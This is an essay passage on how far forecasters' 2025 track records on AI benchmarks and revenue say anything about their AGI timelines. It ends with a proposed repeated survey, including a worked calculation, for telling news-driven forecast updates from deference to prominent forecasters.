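The forecasts for 2025 give no reason to trust people with early dates more than people with later ones, or the reverse. But they don't show that both groups are equally good guides to AGI, because one year and five tests whose scores tend to rise together amount to few independent trials. The comparison also left out most of the disagreement about timelines. Half the participants expected human-level AI by 2030 and another 40% by 2040, so about four in five of the later group still expected it in the 2030s. Hardly any participants thought it was 50 years away.

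Progress on the tests may not be good evidence about when AGI will arrive. People who expected AGI later did tend to forecast slower progress on the tests, but someone can expect rapid progress on them and still expect AGI late if they think the tests have little to do with the work people are paid for. According to Epoch AI, this is a crucial difference between Lifland and Ege Erdil, who has argued that AGI is several decades away. Both could have forecast every score perfectly without learning which of them was right. The participants' record also supports some caution, because their revenue forecasts were much less accurate. They expected three leading AI companies to reach a combined $16 billion a year, but the figure was $30.4 billion.

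A person's own record is better evidence of whether to trust their forecasts than which camp they belong to. Cotra came third of the 421, which is a good reason to take her short-range forecasts seriously. But within three months of making her next set, she thought part of it was far too cautious, so even an excellent year is limited evidence about the following one. A good short-range record gives much less reason to trust anyone's date for AGI, because those dates have not been scored yet.

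Forecasters in the survey did respond to a single event. While people were still answering, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the best score on the mathematics problems from 2% to about 24%. The median forecast was around 30% below the eventual result before the announcement and about 10% above it afterwards. A crowd's forecasts can therefore shift within weeks in response to public news.

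### Asking the same people again

To tell whether people changed their forecasts because of news or because they were copying others, researchers would need to survey the same people several times a year. Each time, respondents would give a median date for AGI under one fixed definition, name the people or reports they relied on most, and say when and why they last changed their date. Asking soon after each change matters, given how much Lifland had forgotten within two years.

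When two sources disagreed, the answers could solve the equation that defeats a single survey. Suppose that after the same run of news, Kokotajlo moves 1.5 years earlier and Metaculus moves 0.75 years later on the same question. People who rely on Kokotajlo move 1 year earlier, and people who rely on Metaculus move 0.1 years earlier. If both sets of people would have responded to the news alone in the same way, then

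c = (1 − 0.1) / (1.5 + 0.75) = 0.4,

and b = 1 − 0.4 × 1.5 = 0.4. Kokotajlo's followers would have moved by 0.4 years because of the news and by 0.6 because of him.

The assumption in that calculation is doubtful, because people tend to trust forecasters who already think as they do. Kokotajlo's followers might be more impressed than Metaculus's by the same new model, even if they never heard his reaction to it. The dates of forecast changes would help show whether they copied him. If his followers changed their forecasts in the week a model came out and he published his update a month later, they weren't copying it.

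People could also say in advance what would change their minds. When discussing his bet with Yudkowsky, Christiano said that AI success at the International Mathematical Olympiad might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%. If participants wrote down a few such predictions and one of the events happened, a researcher could compare each person's predicted change with their actual one. A change much larger than predicted that came after a trusted forecaster had spoken would be fairly good evidence of deference.

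The survey should ask for both independent impressions and all-things-considered views. One forecaster, commenting on Ord's essay about broad timelines, said they usually give probabilities close to their independent impression to avoid starting information cascades, but found it hard to separate that impression from their all-things-considered view. Their answers would therefore look more independent than the beliefs they act on.

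The AI Digest has opened a 2026 round of its survey, so it could add a question about sources and match each person's answers across years. It would need many more effective altruists than the 91 people who answered Clarke's survey, because comparing the followers of two forecasters requires a reasonable number of followers for each.
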